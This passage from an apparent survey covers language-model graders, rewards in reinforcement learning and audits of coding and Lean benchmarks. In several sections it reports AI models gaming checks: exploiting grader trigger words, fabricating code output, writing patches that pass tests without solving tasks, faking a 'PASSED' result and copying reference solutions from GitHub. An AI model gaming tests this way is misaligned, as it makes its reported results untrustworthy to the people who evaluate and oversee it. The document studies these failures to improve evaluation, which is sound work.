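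When its own answer was the wrong one, Qwen2.5-72B still chose it in 86% of the mathematics pairs and 73% of the general knowledge pairs. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. In programming, this tendency was less strongly linked to ability, though large models still chose their own faulty program in roughly 50% to 75% of cases.

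Chen, Wei and colleagues also report that, in mathematics, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of its own answer in such pairs were justified. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because a grader that always chose its own answer would get the same result if that answer were right in 96.6% of the pairs. The 86% is more informative because it covers only cases in which the grader should have preferred the other answer.

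Even the 86% doesn't show that the model favours its own answers because it wrote them. A model that makes a mistake while answering is likely to repeat it while grading, and would then prefer the wrong answer whoever wrote it. A cleaner test would compare how the model grades its own wrong answer with how it grades the same wrong answer from another model.

The results of Krumdick and colleagues fit the explanation that graders accept wrong answers when they make the same mistake themselves. Their graders wrongly accepted their own responses more often than other models' responses, and the difference was especially large when the grader had no reference or used its own answer as one. An expert reference reduced the difference. Something specific to a model's own text may also contribute. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites experiments by Panickssery and colleagues in which models that were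 better at recognizing their own text also favoured it more, and fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies. Those experiments used open-ended tasks without a checkable answer.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that having the grader reason at length before its verdict reduced the harmful preference. In Kohli's panel, reasoning made the graders' errors more alike. These results are compatible because the first concerns a grader's preference for its own mistakes, while the second concerns the overlap between different graders' mistakes.

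### Wording of the prompt and of the response

Rephrasing a prompt without changing its criteria had little effect in these experiments. Krumdick and colleagues reworded their grading instructions and found no meaningful difference. In Kohli's experiment, new wording and a reversed list of labels changed the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.5% and 72.9%, and left the number of effective votes almost unchanged. Individual verdicts can still flip in both directions when the average is stable.

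Qwen2.5-72B lost accuracy when Liu and colleagues gave it another benchmark's prompt. That doesn't contradict these results, because the prompt also had different instructions for grading and replying.

The wording of the response can matter far more. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which the response contained no answer, only a punctuation mark or a phrase such as "Thought Process:". On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of such responses, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. Training a grader on responses that break off early, labelled as incorrect, cut the rate to 0.1%. The next section covers what happens when training leads a model to produce such a phrase.

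### Which biases a deterministic check removes

An answer matcher does not assess the reasoning, so a well-argued wrong answer has no advantage over a poorly argued one, and a response without an answer fails. The source of the answer and the difficulty of the problem don't matter either, except that hard problems may have answers in more complicated notation.

A pair of checks keeps this protection if both must accept an answer. In a cascade where either check can accept it, the grader's leniency towards strong models, or towards its own answers, affects the score directly. The cascade is especially vulnerable to this bias when the grader also competes on the leaderboard, because it then grades its own answers that the other check rejected.

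A matcher's errors come from notation rather than mathematics, so they differ from a language model's. Kohli's formula gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. Adding a tenth model grader like the other nine would raise the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 2.21. Adding a check whose errors were unrelated to theirs would instead lower the average correlation to 0.313 and raise the number of effective votes to 2.62. The calculation assumes similar error rates, and an actual matcher would be more useful in a separate role than as one of ten votes.

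When the reference is wrong, the matcher rejects every correct answer that conflicts with it. A gate keeps all of those rejections. A cascade can reverse a few of them if the grader accepts the answer despite the reference, but the graders in *No Free Labels* mostly followed the reference. Two checks that share a faulty reference are therefore not independent, even if they differ in other respects.

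Some judgements also can't be made by a deterministic check. In the experiment with student programs, a test suite can confirm that a model's corrected program works, but it can't determine whether a comment on line 3 correctly describes the student's mistake, which is the judgement the graders got wrong.

### Graders that lean towards rejection

Several graders are instead too strict, including GPT-4.1 on the disputed responses of VerifierBench and the grader of fire-safety answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a more extreme case, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model (a model that gives each response a numerical score). It rejected 39.2% of right responses and accepted 2.0% of wrong ones. The wrong responses in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to reject.

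Of Jain and colleagues' 14 graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). Because most comments were valid, it would give the six models an average score of about 81%, when the true figure is 92.4%. The veto's uncorrected score is much closer to the true figure, but Gemini distinguishes valid from invalid comments better, with a J of 0.37 compared with the veto's 0.26. An evaluator who knew Gemini's error rates could correct its score.

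Whether a grader will be too strict or too lenient is hard to predict from its set-up. Among graders given a reference, GPT-4.1 was too strict, while the one that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500 was too lenient. Zhou and colleagues' graders, which had no reference, accepted strong models' mistakes and also rejected correct solutions to hard problems. Anyone choosing a remedy needs to know the direction of the bias first, because a minority veto would make graders that are already too strict reject even more correct answers.

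## Training runs that use graders as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, a grader accepts or rejects each one, and the training program makes the accepted responses more likely. Most studies in this section use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant, which compares each response with the others to the same question. If r is a response's reward, 1 if accepted and 0 if rejected, its *advantage* is

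A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If the grader accepts two of eight responses, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of 1.7 and each rejected one −0.6. Training raises the probability of the two accepted responses and lowers that of the other six. If the grader accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

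False rejections therefore do the most harm on hard questions. If only one response in eight is right and the grader rejects it, the group provides no training signal. If all eight are wrong and the grader accepts one, that response gets an advantage of 2.6, and the model learns to write more responses like it.

Training tests a grader harder than a fixed set of answers does, because the model changes its answers in response to the grader's verdicts. If a grader wrongly accepts an odd kind of response that makes up one in a thousand answers, the error barely lowers its measured accuracy on a fixed set. During training, those responses earn a reward, so the model writes them more often and the grader's false acceptance rate rises.

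### What matchers miss

Huang, Zeng and colleagues, in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured graders on a fixed set of answers and then trained models using those graders as the reward. The fixed set had 8,000 responses to questions from four collections of mathematics problems. GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93). The table shows the recall of three matchers on responses by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. It adds a fifth collection, WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance.

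| Matcher | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The matchers' precision on mathematics was at least 99%, so almost all their errors were rejections of right answers. The 86% average recall that Huang and colleagues emphasize is for the VERL matcher, which mostly compares strings. The other two matchers average 92% and 93% on the same four collections.

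Recall was lower on harder collections and when stronger models wrote the responses. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop with stronger models to difficult questions that only those models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. In one of their examples, the matcher rejects 45° when the reference answer is π/4.

### A cascade as the reward

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, first with the Hugging Face matcher alone and then with a cascade in which an off-the-shelf grader, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, could accept answers the matcher had rejected. On the fixed set, the grader recovered only half of the correct DeepScaleR answers that the matcher had missed, and about 30% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Because the matcher had already settled most cases, the cascade still had a precision of 98.6%, and recall rose from 93.5% to 96.8%.

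The model trained with the cascade averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the model trained with the matcher alone. Training with the cascade took 25.7% longer, but running the matcher-only training for longer did not eliminate the difference. The table also gives results for two graders fine-tuned for verification and for two other training collections. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) in a run.

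| Reward | DeepScaleR, six mathematics benchmarks | Skywork-OR1, same benchmarks | WebInstruct-Verified, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Matcher alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Matcher, then off-the-shelf 1.5B model | 57.3% | – | – |
| Matcher, then general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Matcher, then R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

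The gain from general-verifier was largest on WebInstruct-Verified, where the matcher missed more than half of the right answers.

### A better grader that training exploited

Huang and colleagues made the last grader in the table by fine-tuning the same off-the-shelf 1.5B model on about 20,000 examples whose verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers the matcher had rejected, fine-tuning raised the grader's average recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. By these measures, it should have given a better reward than the original model.

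After about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, the reward from this grader rose sharply. The researchers also had GPT-4o grade each checkpoint's responses to 1,000 training questions, and those scores fell. The model had learned to give responses that the grader accepted but GPT-4o rejected. Benchmark accuracy then collapsed, but the table doesn't show this because it reports each run's best checkpoint. The grader's reward and GPT-4o's scores also diverged after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on WebInstruct-Verified, where the final result was slightly below the untrained model's.

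GPT-4o was not a fully independent check on the grader, because it had also labelled the fixed set and the fine-tuning examples. If both made the same mistake, it would not have shown up as a gap between the two rewards. The fall in benchmark accuracy is separate evidence of the damage.

The researchers saw no sign of exploitation with General-verifier, which another team had fine-tuned, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the failure. General-verifier also did better on the fixed set than any other grader tested, but its higher accuracy did not help much. It recovered 80% of the correct DeepScaleR answers that the matcher had missed, compared with 50% for the off-the-shelf model, yet the two graders led to almost the same benchmark score.

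A grader that causes no trouble as a reward may still accept responses that contain no answer, as some graders in the previous section did. Huang and colleagues suspect that their 7B model was too weak to find this flaw in the off-the-shelf grader, so a stronger model might still exploit it. They recommend graders that output a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. The reward from one of these, xVerify-3B, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout a training run, but a single run on one collection is limited evidence.

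### A small grader for rejected answers

In *TinyV* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues built a grader for the second step of a cascade. They first checked how many of the answers rejected by Prime Verifier, a widely used matcher, were right. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of 226,000 rejected responses (38.5%) were right, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, so it is not a false rejection rate.

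Early in the training of Qwen2.5-7B, the matcher marked no response correct for about 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for the language-model graders. The matcher therefore removed the training signal from about 15% of the questions by rejecting every correct response to them.

TinyV is a 1.5B model fine-tuned on 159,000 labelled examples, half of which are correct answers. It checks only the answers that the matcher rejects and adds 6% to the training time. With TinyV, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

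For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of that gain came from HardVerify-Math, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The changes on the other three were +1.0, −1.2 and +0.8 points. Xu and colleagues built HardVerify-Math from questions whose answers are hard for matchers to verify, and a language model graded the responses. They also chose training questions on which the matcher had made false rejections. Both choices favour TinyV, so the benefit on an ordinary mixture of questions is probably smaller. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false acceptance rate is unreported.

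### Ranking answers within the matcher's verdict

In a cascade, the model grader can overturn a rejection. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, limit it further with a method called HERO, which combines a matcher with a reward model that scores each response. The matcher's verdict sets the range of the reward:

- a rejected response gets between −α and α
- an accepted response gets between 1 − β and 1 + β

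The reward model determines each response's position within that range, with the best response at the top and the worst at the bottom. Tao and colleagues set α and β to 0.05 or 0.1, so a rejected response can never receive a higher reward than an accepted one.

HERO is designed to learn even from groups in which the matcher gives every response the same verdict. If the matcher rejects all eight responses, HERO still ranks them by the reward model's scores. The narrow range does little to limit the reward model's influence in such a group. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales up the small differences between rewards, so the reward model's scores alone determine what the model learns. The matcher limits that influence only when a group has both accepted and rejected responses.

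The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B after training on 2,000 problems. The first number in each cell is the average score on four benchmarks whose answers are easy to check. The second is the average score, as graded by GPT-4o, on two benchmarks whose answers are hard for a matcher to check. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% and 47.1%.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Matcher alone | HERO |
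|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4% / 54.6% | 58.3% / 57.1% | 62.0% / 66.3% |
| Hard to check | 55.1% / 53.7% | 47.4% / 54.2% | 56.8% / 56.5% |
| Half of each | 55.1% / 54.0% | 56.1% / 58.9% | 58.8% / 64.1% |

HERO did best in every row, but its lead over the reward model was smallest when the training problems were hard to check. The researchers picked those problems because generated solutions failed the matcher's check, so some may have been hard to solve rather than hard to check. Adding the two rewards with fixed weights did little better than the matcher alone, which suggests that keeping them in separate ranges matters. Replacing the 7B reward model with one ten times larger made no clear difference.

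Using the reward model alone was risky. In one run on hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150.

The reward model was AceMath-7B-RM, which looked very strict in the previous section's test. Tao and colleagues tested it on 750 responses to the HardVerify-Math problems. At the strictest threshold they tried, it rejected 37.6% of the correct responses, almost the same share as in the earlier test. But it accepted 18.1% of the wrong ones, about nine times the earlier share. The two tests used different problems, and the corrupted responses in the earlier test may also have been easier to reject.

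### How accurate a grader has to be

Yan and colleagues trained models with graders of different accuracy in their work on VerifyBench. According to Gupta and Joshi, graders at most 81% accurate made the model worse than it was before training, while graders at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures are a rough guide at best, because accuracy does not separate false acceptances from false rejections. Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee a much better result. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed set but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

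### Random errors

Grader errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the response is right. The average reward for a right response then exceeds that for a wrong one by Youden's index (J). As long as J is positive, training still favors right responses, but more weakly than it would with an error-free grader.

In a mathematical analysis described by Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model learns at a speed proportional to J if J is positive, drifts without learning if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. Their experiments on code generation agreed with the theory, but false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J. At J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 with mostly false rejections and 14.6 with mostly false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

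The survey also cites an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. When half the rewards were reversed (J = 0), the model learned nothing.

Slower learning can still mean a worse model if training stops after a fixed number of steps. Many training programs also penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that, with this penalty, the final result depends on J however long training lasts.

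### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random grader errors with systematic ones, which depend on the content of the question and response. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because a program can always compute the right answer. They built known errors into the grader and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B.

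| Error built into the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Delay: slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers that use a certain formula marker | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Plateau: improvement stops early |
| Accepts every response containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts every response containing "python" | Collapse |

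A false rejection tied to a format only delays learning, because the model learns to avoid the format and then gets correct rewards. False acceptances are worse because the model learns to produce wrong answers that the grader accepts. When the grader accepted nearly right answers, its false acceptance rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned the same reward, which left the model little to learn from.

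Youden's index (J) also explains the plateau. Among responses that contain the trigger word, the grader accepts right and wrong answers alike, so J is zero. J can be high at the start of training, when few responses contain the word, and fall to zero once they all do.

Accuracy plateaus or collapses depending on what else the model learns along with the word. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, models trained with the "Certainly" error opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly, reaching a final accuracy of 64.3%. With the "python" error, the model wrote code that was never run and made up the code's output, and its final accuracy was 0.6%. Training with an error-free grader gave 85.6%.

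The size of the drop depended on how often the trigger appeared at the start and how much extra reward it brought. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the extra reward was too small. The grader's initial error rate did not predict the drop well. Egashira and colleagues found that a grader that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though it made more errors.

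Gupta and Joshi report that using an exact grader on every tenth step meant runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but that preventing a collapse took an exact grader on every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger.

These triggers are artificial, and if a program can identify every right answer to a task, the task doesn't need a model grader. But the experiments show why Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned grader could have better static scores and still ruin a training run.

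### Systematic errors that a model cannot exploit

Some systematic grading errors are tied to particular questions, and the model cannot produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which thin unit tests wrongly accepted some programs. The training reward was 8.4 points higher than with better tests, but accuracy on new tasks was almost unchanged, and the wrong acceptances did not increase over 800 steps.

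Wrong reference answers did more harm. Zhu and Kang replaced references with wrong answers that the model itself had written. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

### When an imperfect grader is good enough

Plesner and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*. Gupta and Joshi report that when Plesner's team reversed all the rewards for up to 15% of the groups, the best validation score stayed within two points of the score with correct rewards. This agrees with the other results on random errors, because the model could not cause the reversals.

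Reversing individual rewards did more harm, with a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points when only 10% were reversed. This is probably because scattered errors affect more groups. In groups of eight, reversing 10% of rewards at random would put at least one wrong reward in 57% of the groups. Random reversals also create a false signal in groups where every response is wrong, while reversing all the rewards in such a group leaves every advantage at zero.

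Plesner and colleagues also trained with actual model graders. With a 4B grader, progress stalled and the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.871 with a 30B grader. So the claim in the paper's title holds for random errors of moderate size, but not for every real grader.

Plesner and colleagues recommend putting precision first, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximizing J. Precision is the safer priority when a model might learn to trigger the grader's false acceptances, but neither precision nor J, measured before training, shows whether the model will learn to do this. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on responses from the model being trained, at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trustworthy reward alongside the one used for training.

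### Mostly Qwen, mostly mathematics

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Other models can respond differently. For example, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, even though J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B had tolerated a higher percentage of reversed rewards.

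Qwen models can also improve for reasons unrelated to the grader. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the benchmark may have been in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

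Comparing two rewards on the same Qwen model removes part of this problem because both runs start with the same knowledge. But the cascades from Huang and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues improved average scores on mathematics benchmarks by only two to three points. Confirming the size of such differences requires repeated runs on other model families.

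## Audits of benchmarks in use

Even an exact deterministic check can give the wrong verdict if the test, stored answer or formal statement it uses is wrong. Auditors have looked for such faults in benchmarks that developers already use to compare models.

### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench gives a model a problem report from an open-source Python project and asks for a change to the code. The model's change must pass the tests that came with the project's own fix, which the model never sees. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

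OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of that cleaned set. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked every issue they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

- 49 had tests that were too narrow, meaning that they required one particular implementation.
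- 26 had tests that were too wide, because they checked for behavior the description did not mention.
- 7 had other faults.

In a narrow case from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function another name. In a wide case from the algebra library SymPy, the project's fix resolved three separate reports. The benchmark describes only one of them but tests all three.

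The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose to audit, which o3 often failed. Across all 500 problems, at least 82 (16.4%) are flawed. o3 consistently solved the other 362, so their tests accept at least one solution that a model is likely to write, though they may reject other correct ones. Even 82 flawed problems matter near the top of the leaderboard, because a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

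Some models pass flawed tests because they remember the project's code, so passing reflects memory more than programming skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

An audit of problems that models fail is also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong programs. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched directly for such tests in 49 SWE-bench Verified problems from two projects. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches (code changes) intended to pass the tests without solving the problem, and Rajan compared how they behaved with how the project's fix behaved. On 11 of the 49 problems (22%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently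 from the fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote such a patch for 28 or 29 problems in each of three runs.

Code that behaves differently from the project's fix is not always wrong. The rates were 8% for the older model and 22% on average for the newer one when counting only differences on inputs that the problem report describes. Both models had seen part of the correct fix, which makes an attack easier. The rates therefore depend on the attacker as well as the tests.

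### Five counts of the same 731 tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 longer programming tasks. In July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review identified 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers judged each task before looking at the filter's analysis, and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI does not report a human review of the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

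Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, but the two reviews counted only 66% to 73% as sound, so the models must have passed some broken ones. This can happen when the tests cover too little of the requested feature.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same tasks to repair them. In the main round, a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, and a human auditor reviewed its flags. A second model examined failed attempts and decided whether the programmer or the task was at fault. Together, these checks flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking every flag, and a final review covered the whole set. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89.

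That total of 480 is much higher than OpenAI's because it includes 247 tasks with faults in the grading set-up or the computing environment, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary. Another 21 had miscellaneous changes. In the remaining 212, the instructions omitted a requirement, contradicted the tests or gave away part of the solution, or the tests checked too little. These 212 tasks make up 29% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two groups may not contain the same tasks.

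*One to More, More to One* (2026) used a stricter standard of evidence for its own evaluation, excluding a task only if someone had published evidence of a fault in that particular task. A public audit by Kim supplied such evidence for 112 tasks, and OpenAI's audit added one.

| Basis for counting a SWE-Bench Pro task as faulty | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence for the individual task (Kim's audit) | 112 | 15% |
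| AI agents, with a researcher's final decision | 200 | 27% |
| Faults in instructions or tests, from the repair project | 212 | 29% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 34% |
| Every task repaired or discarded | 480 | 66% |

The percentage of a benchmark that is broken means little without a definition of "broken." All five counts are still large compared with the few points that often separate leading models.

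To test their repaired instructions, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, write a program from the new instructions alone. The repair went into the benchmark only if that program passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that a competent person can pass the tests by following the instructions, but it does not show that the tests reject wrong programs.

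Rajan later attacked 100 of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark. On 23 of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced a patch that passed the benchmark's tests but failed an extra test that the reference solution passed. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries in general, but it only looked up the 16 queries in the tests. Models judged these patches wrong, and no person labelled them. Dan and colleagues had discarded 33 tasks for insufficient tests, but their engineers did not write new tests for the rest.

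Leading models seem to exploit such gaps rarely when simply asked to solve the task. On another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five top models and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. That is a minimum, because a patch was confirmed as wrong only if it showed a visible difference on a stated requirement and several model reviews agreed.

The computer on which the tests run can also cause grading errors. Dan and colleagues found that under the original grading procedure, a script could replace the Python program with one that printed "PASSED" and receive full marks without changing the project. They now apply each patch to a clean copy of the project before grading it. They also block internet access, because one leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it was counted as solving. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those tasks still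 counted as solved.

### Wrong answers in the key

Wrong reference answers can be common in a benchmark, as in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions written by experts. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites HLE-Verified, which re-examined the benchmark and found that more than 92% of the mathematics problems were valid but only 59.6% of the reference answers were.

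At least 32% of the problems were therefore sound questions whose stored answer failed validation. If all the invalid answers were wrong, a model that solved every valid problem would score no more than about 60%. It could also score below a weaker model that made the same mistakes as the answer key. Improving how the matcher handles notation would not fix either problem.

Programming benchmarks that derive expected outputs from a reference program can also have errors in their answer keys. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming problems, are wrong. Model graders mostly follow a wrong reference, so an auditor who asks a model to check the key for errors has to tell it not to assume the key is right.

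### Formal statements that miss the problem

Lean benchmarks give a model mathematical statements to prove, but Lean does not check that a statement matches the original problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five Lean benchmarks, some in several versions. Their programs scanned every statement for common mistakes and tried to find counterexamples or contradictory conditions.

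The scan produced 4,833 findings, but most are warnings, such as a division where Lean could not confirm that the divisor is nonzero. Only 398 come with machine-checkable evidence of a fault, and half of those (199) concern the use of unproved axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. The totals also count the same problem more than once when it appears in several versions of a benchmark, so dividing them by the number of problems would not give an error rate.

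Two examples from CombiBench, both since corrected, show how a faulty statement can make a problem trivial or impossible.

A problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist concerns an infinite word that repeats with a minimal period N. The Lean version required that the word not repeat with any period smaller than N, including zero. Every word repeats with period zero, because shifting it by zero places leaves it unchanged. No word could meet the condition, so the theorem was vacuous, and a model could prove it from the contradiction without doing the intended mathematics.

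In a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, contestants had to prove that the segments between 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. The Lean version did not require the points to be different. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the Lean statement is false and cannot be proved.

Lean's arithmetic conventions can also change a problem without any visible error. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. One FormalMATH problem claims that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where b is a positive integer. For the number 2, b = 1 should work, but Lean first computes 1 − 4 as 0 and gets 5. No other b gives 2, so the claim is false in Lean.

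In other cases, the original problem is wrong, so a faithful translation into Lean would be wrong too. A ProverBench problem gives a formula for the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, but with two variables swapped. The first pair it gives, x = 2 and y = 5, makes the left side 28 and the right side 40.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how faulty problem statements affect scores, using 20 problems they had proved to be faulty. Two theorem-proving models proved none of the original statements, which were unprovable. After people corrected the statements, one model proved three and the other proved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, and correcting those in the ProofNet benchmark lowered the models' pass rates. The two kinds of fault can partly cancel in an overall score.

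The number of proven faults in miniF2F ranges from 0 to 13 across seven versions, and researchers often do not specify which version they used. Ammanamanchi and colleagues published their checking programs and the audited versions, so others can repeat the scan.

They also describe a failure in which Lean's kernel never received the proof. A bug in older versions of Lean let a search command leave a gap in a proof without the usual warning, and a second error then stopped the program before the kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Evaluators can avoid this by using a corrected version and confirming that the kernel accepted the theorem.

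### Language models as auditors

A test suite can show that a program fails, but not whether the task required the behavior being tested. A language model can compare the instructions with the tests. In one task from the SWE-Bench Pro repair, for example, the instructions implied that a program should report the name "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". Two agent set-ups followed the instructions and failed, and a model identified the mismatch from their failed runs.

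The share of such flags that people confirm varies widely. OpenAI's engineers judged that 249 of the 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks the filter flagged (87%) were broken. In the repair project, engineers rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks. Claims that the instructions gave away the solution were the least reliable, accounting for 26 of those 45 tasks.

Models did much worse in an experiment on Lean statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 92 problems with known labels and asked about six types of error in each, for a total of 552 judgements. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. These figures and its overall accuracy of 54.6% imply about 77 correct flags and 243 false ones, so the model flagged roughly half of the cases with no known error. Some of those flags may have identified real errors that nobody had reported, since many of the labels came from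 community reports and corrections.

The difference comes partly from how common the faults were. Only about 15% of the Lean judgements involved a known error, so even a moderate false alarm rate produced mostly false flags. The OpenAI filter also had evidence from models' attempts, while GPT-5.2 had to compare two statements. Flagging is most useful for deciding what people should examine first, and its precision on one benchmark is a poor guide to its precision on another.

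Checking only the flagged tasks also can't reveal what the auditor missed. In the SWE-Bench Pro repair, 119 of the tasks kept in the benchmark needed an extra sentence or two about a requirement that the tests already enforced. Confirmed flags led to 25 of these repairs, and the final review of the whole set led to the other 94, most of them on tasks that the main round had not flagged.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) adds a requirement that an auditor support each claim by running code. It audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train programming models. To claim that a test rejects correct solutions, a model has to write an alternative solution and show that the test rejects it. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed this fault on 963 tasks, and only one of the two confirmed it on another 128. Together these are 48% of the tasks.

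Running the code proves that the test rejects the alternative solution. Models still judge whether that solution is a reasonable reading of the task, and the two model families could make the same mistake. The 48% is therefore better supported than a count of model opinions alone, but it had no human check like the one in the SWE-Bench Pro audits.

Maintainers can make that final decision themselves. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a workflow for Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. The workflow collects evidence from task descriptions, earlier runs and user reports, then flags possible faults and proposes repairs. The maintainers reviewed these proposals and released the accepted repairs as version 2.1. Rajan later found four wrong solutions that had passed on two tasks in version 2.0, and none of the repairs in version 2.1 addressed them.

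### Tests written by models

When an audit finds a weak test suite, a model can write additional tests, but these also need checking. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to reject known wrong patches and ran each test on the project's correct fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) rejected the correct fix. The rejecting tests that Rajan examined more closely had mistakes such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the documented behavior.

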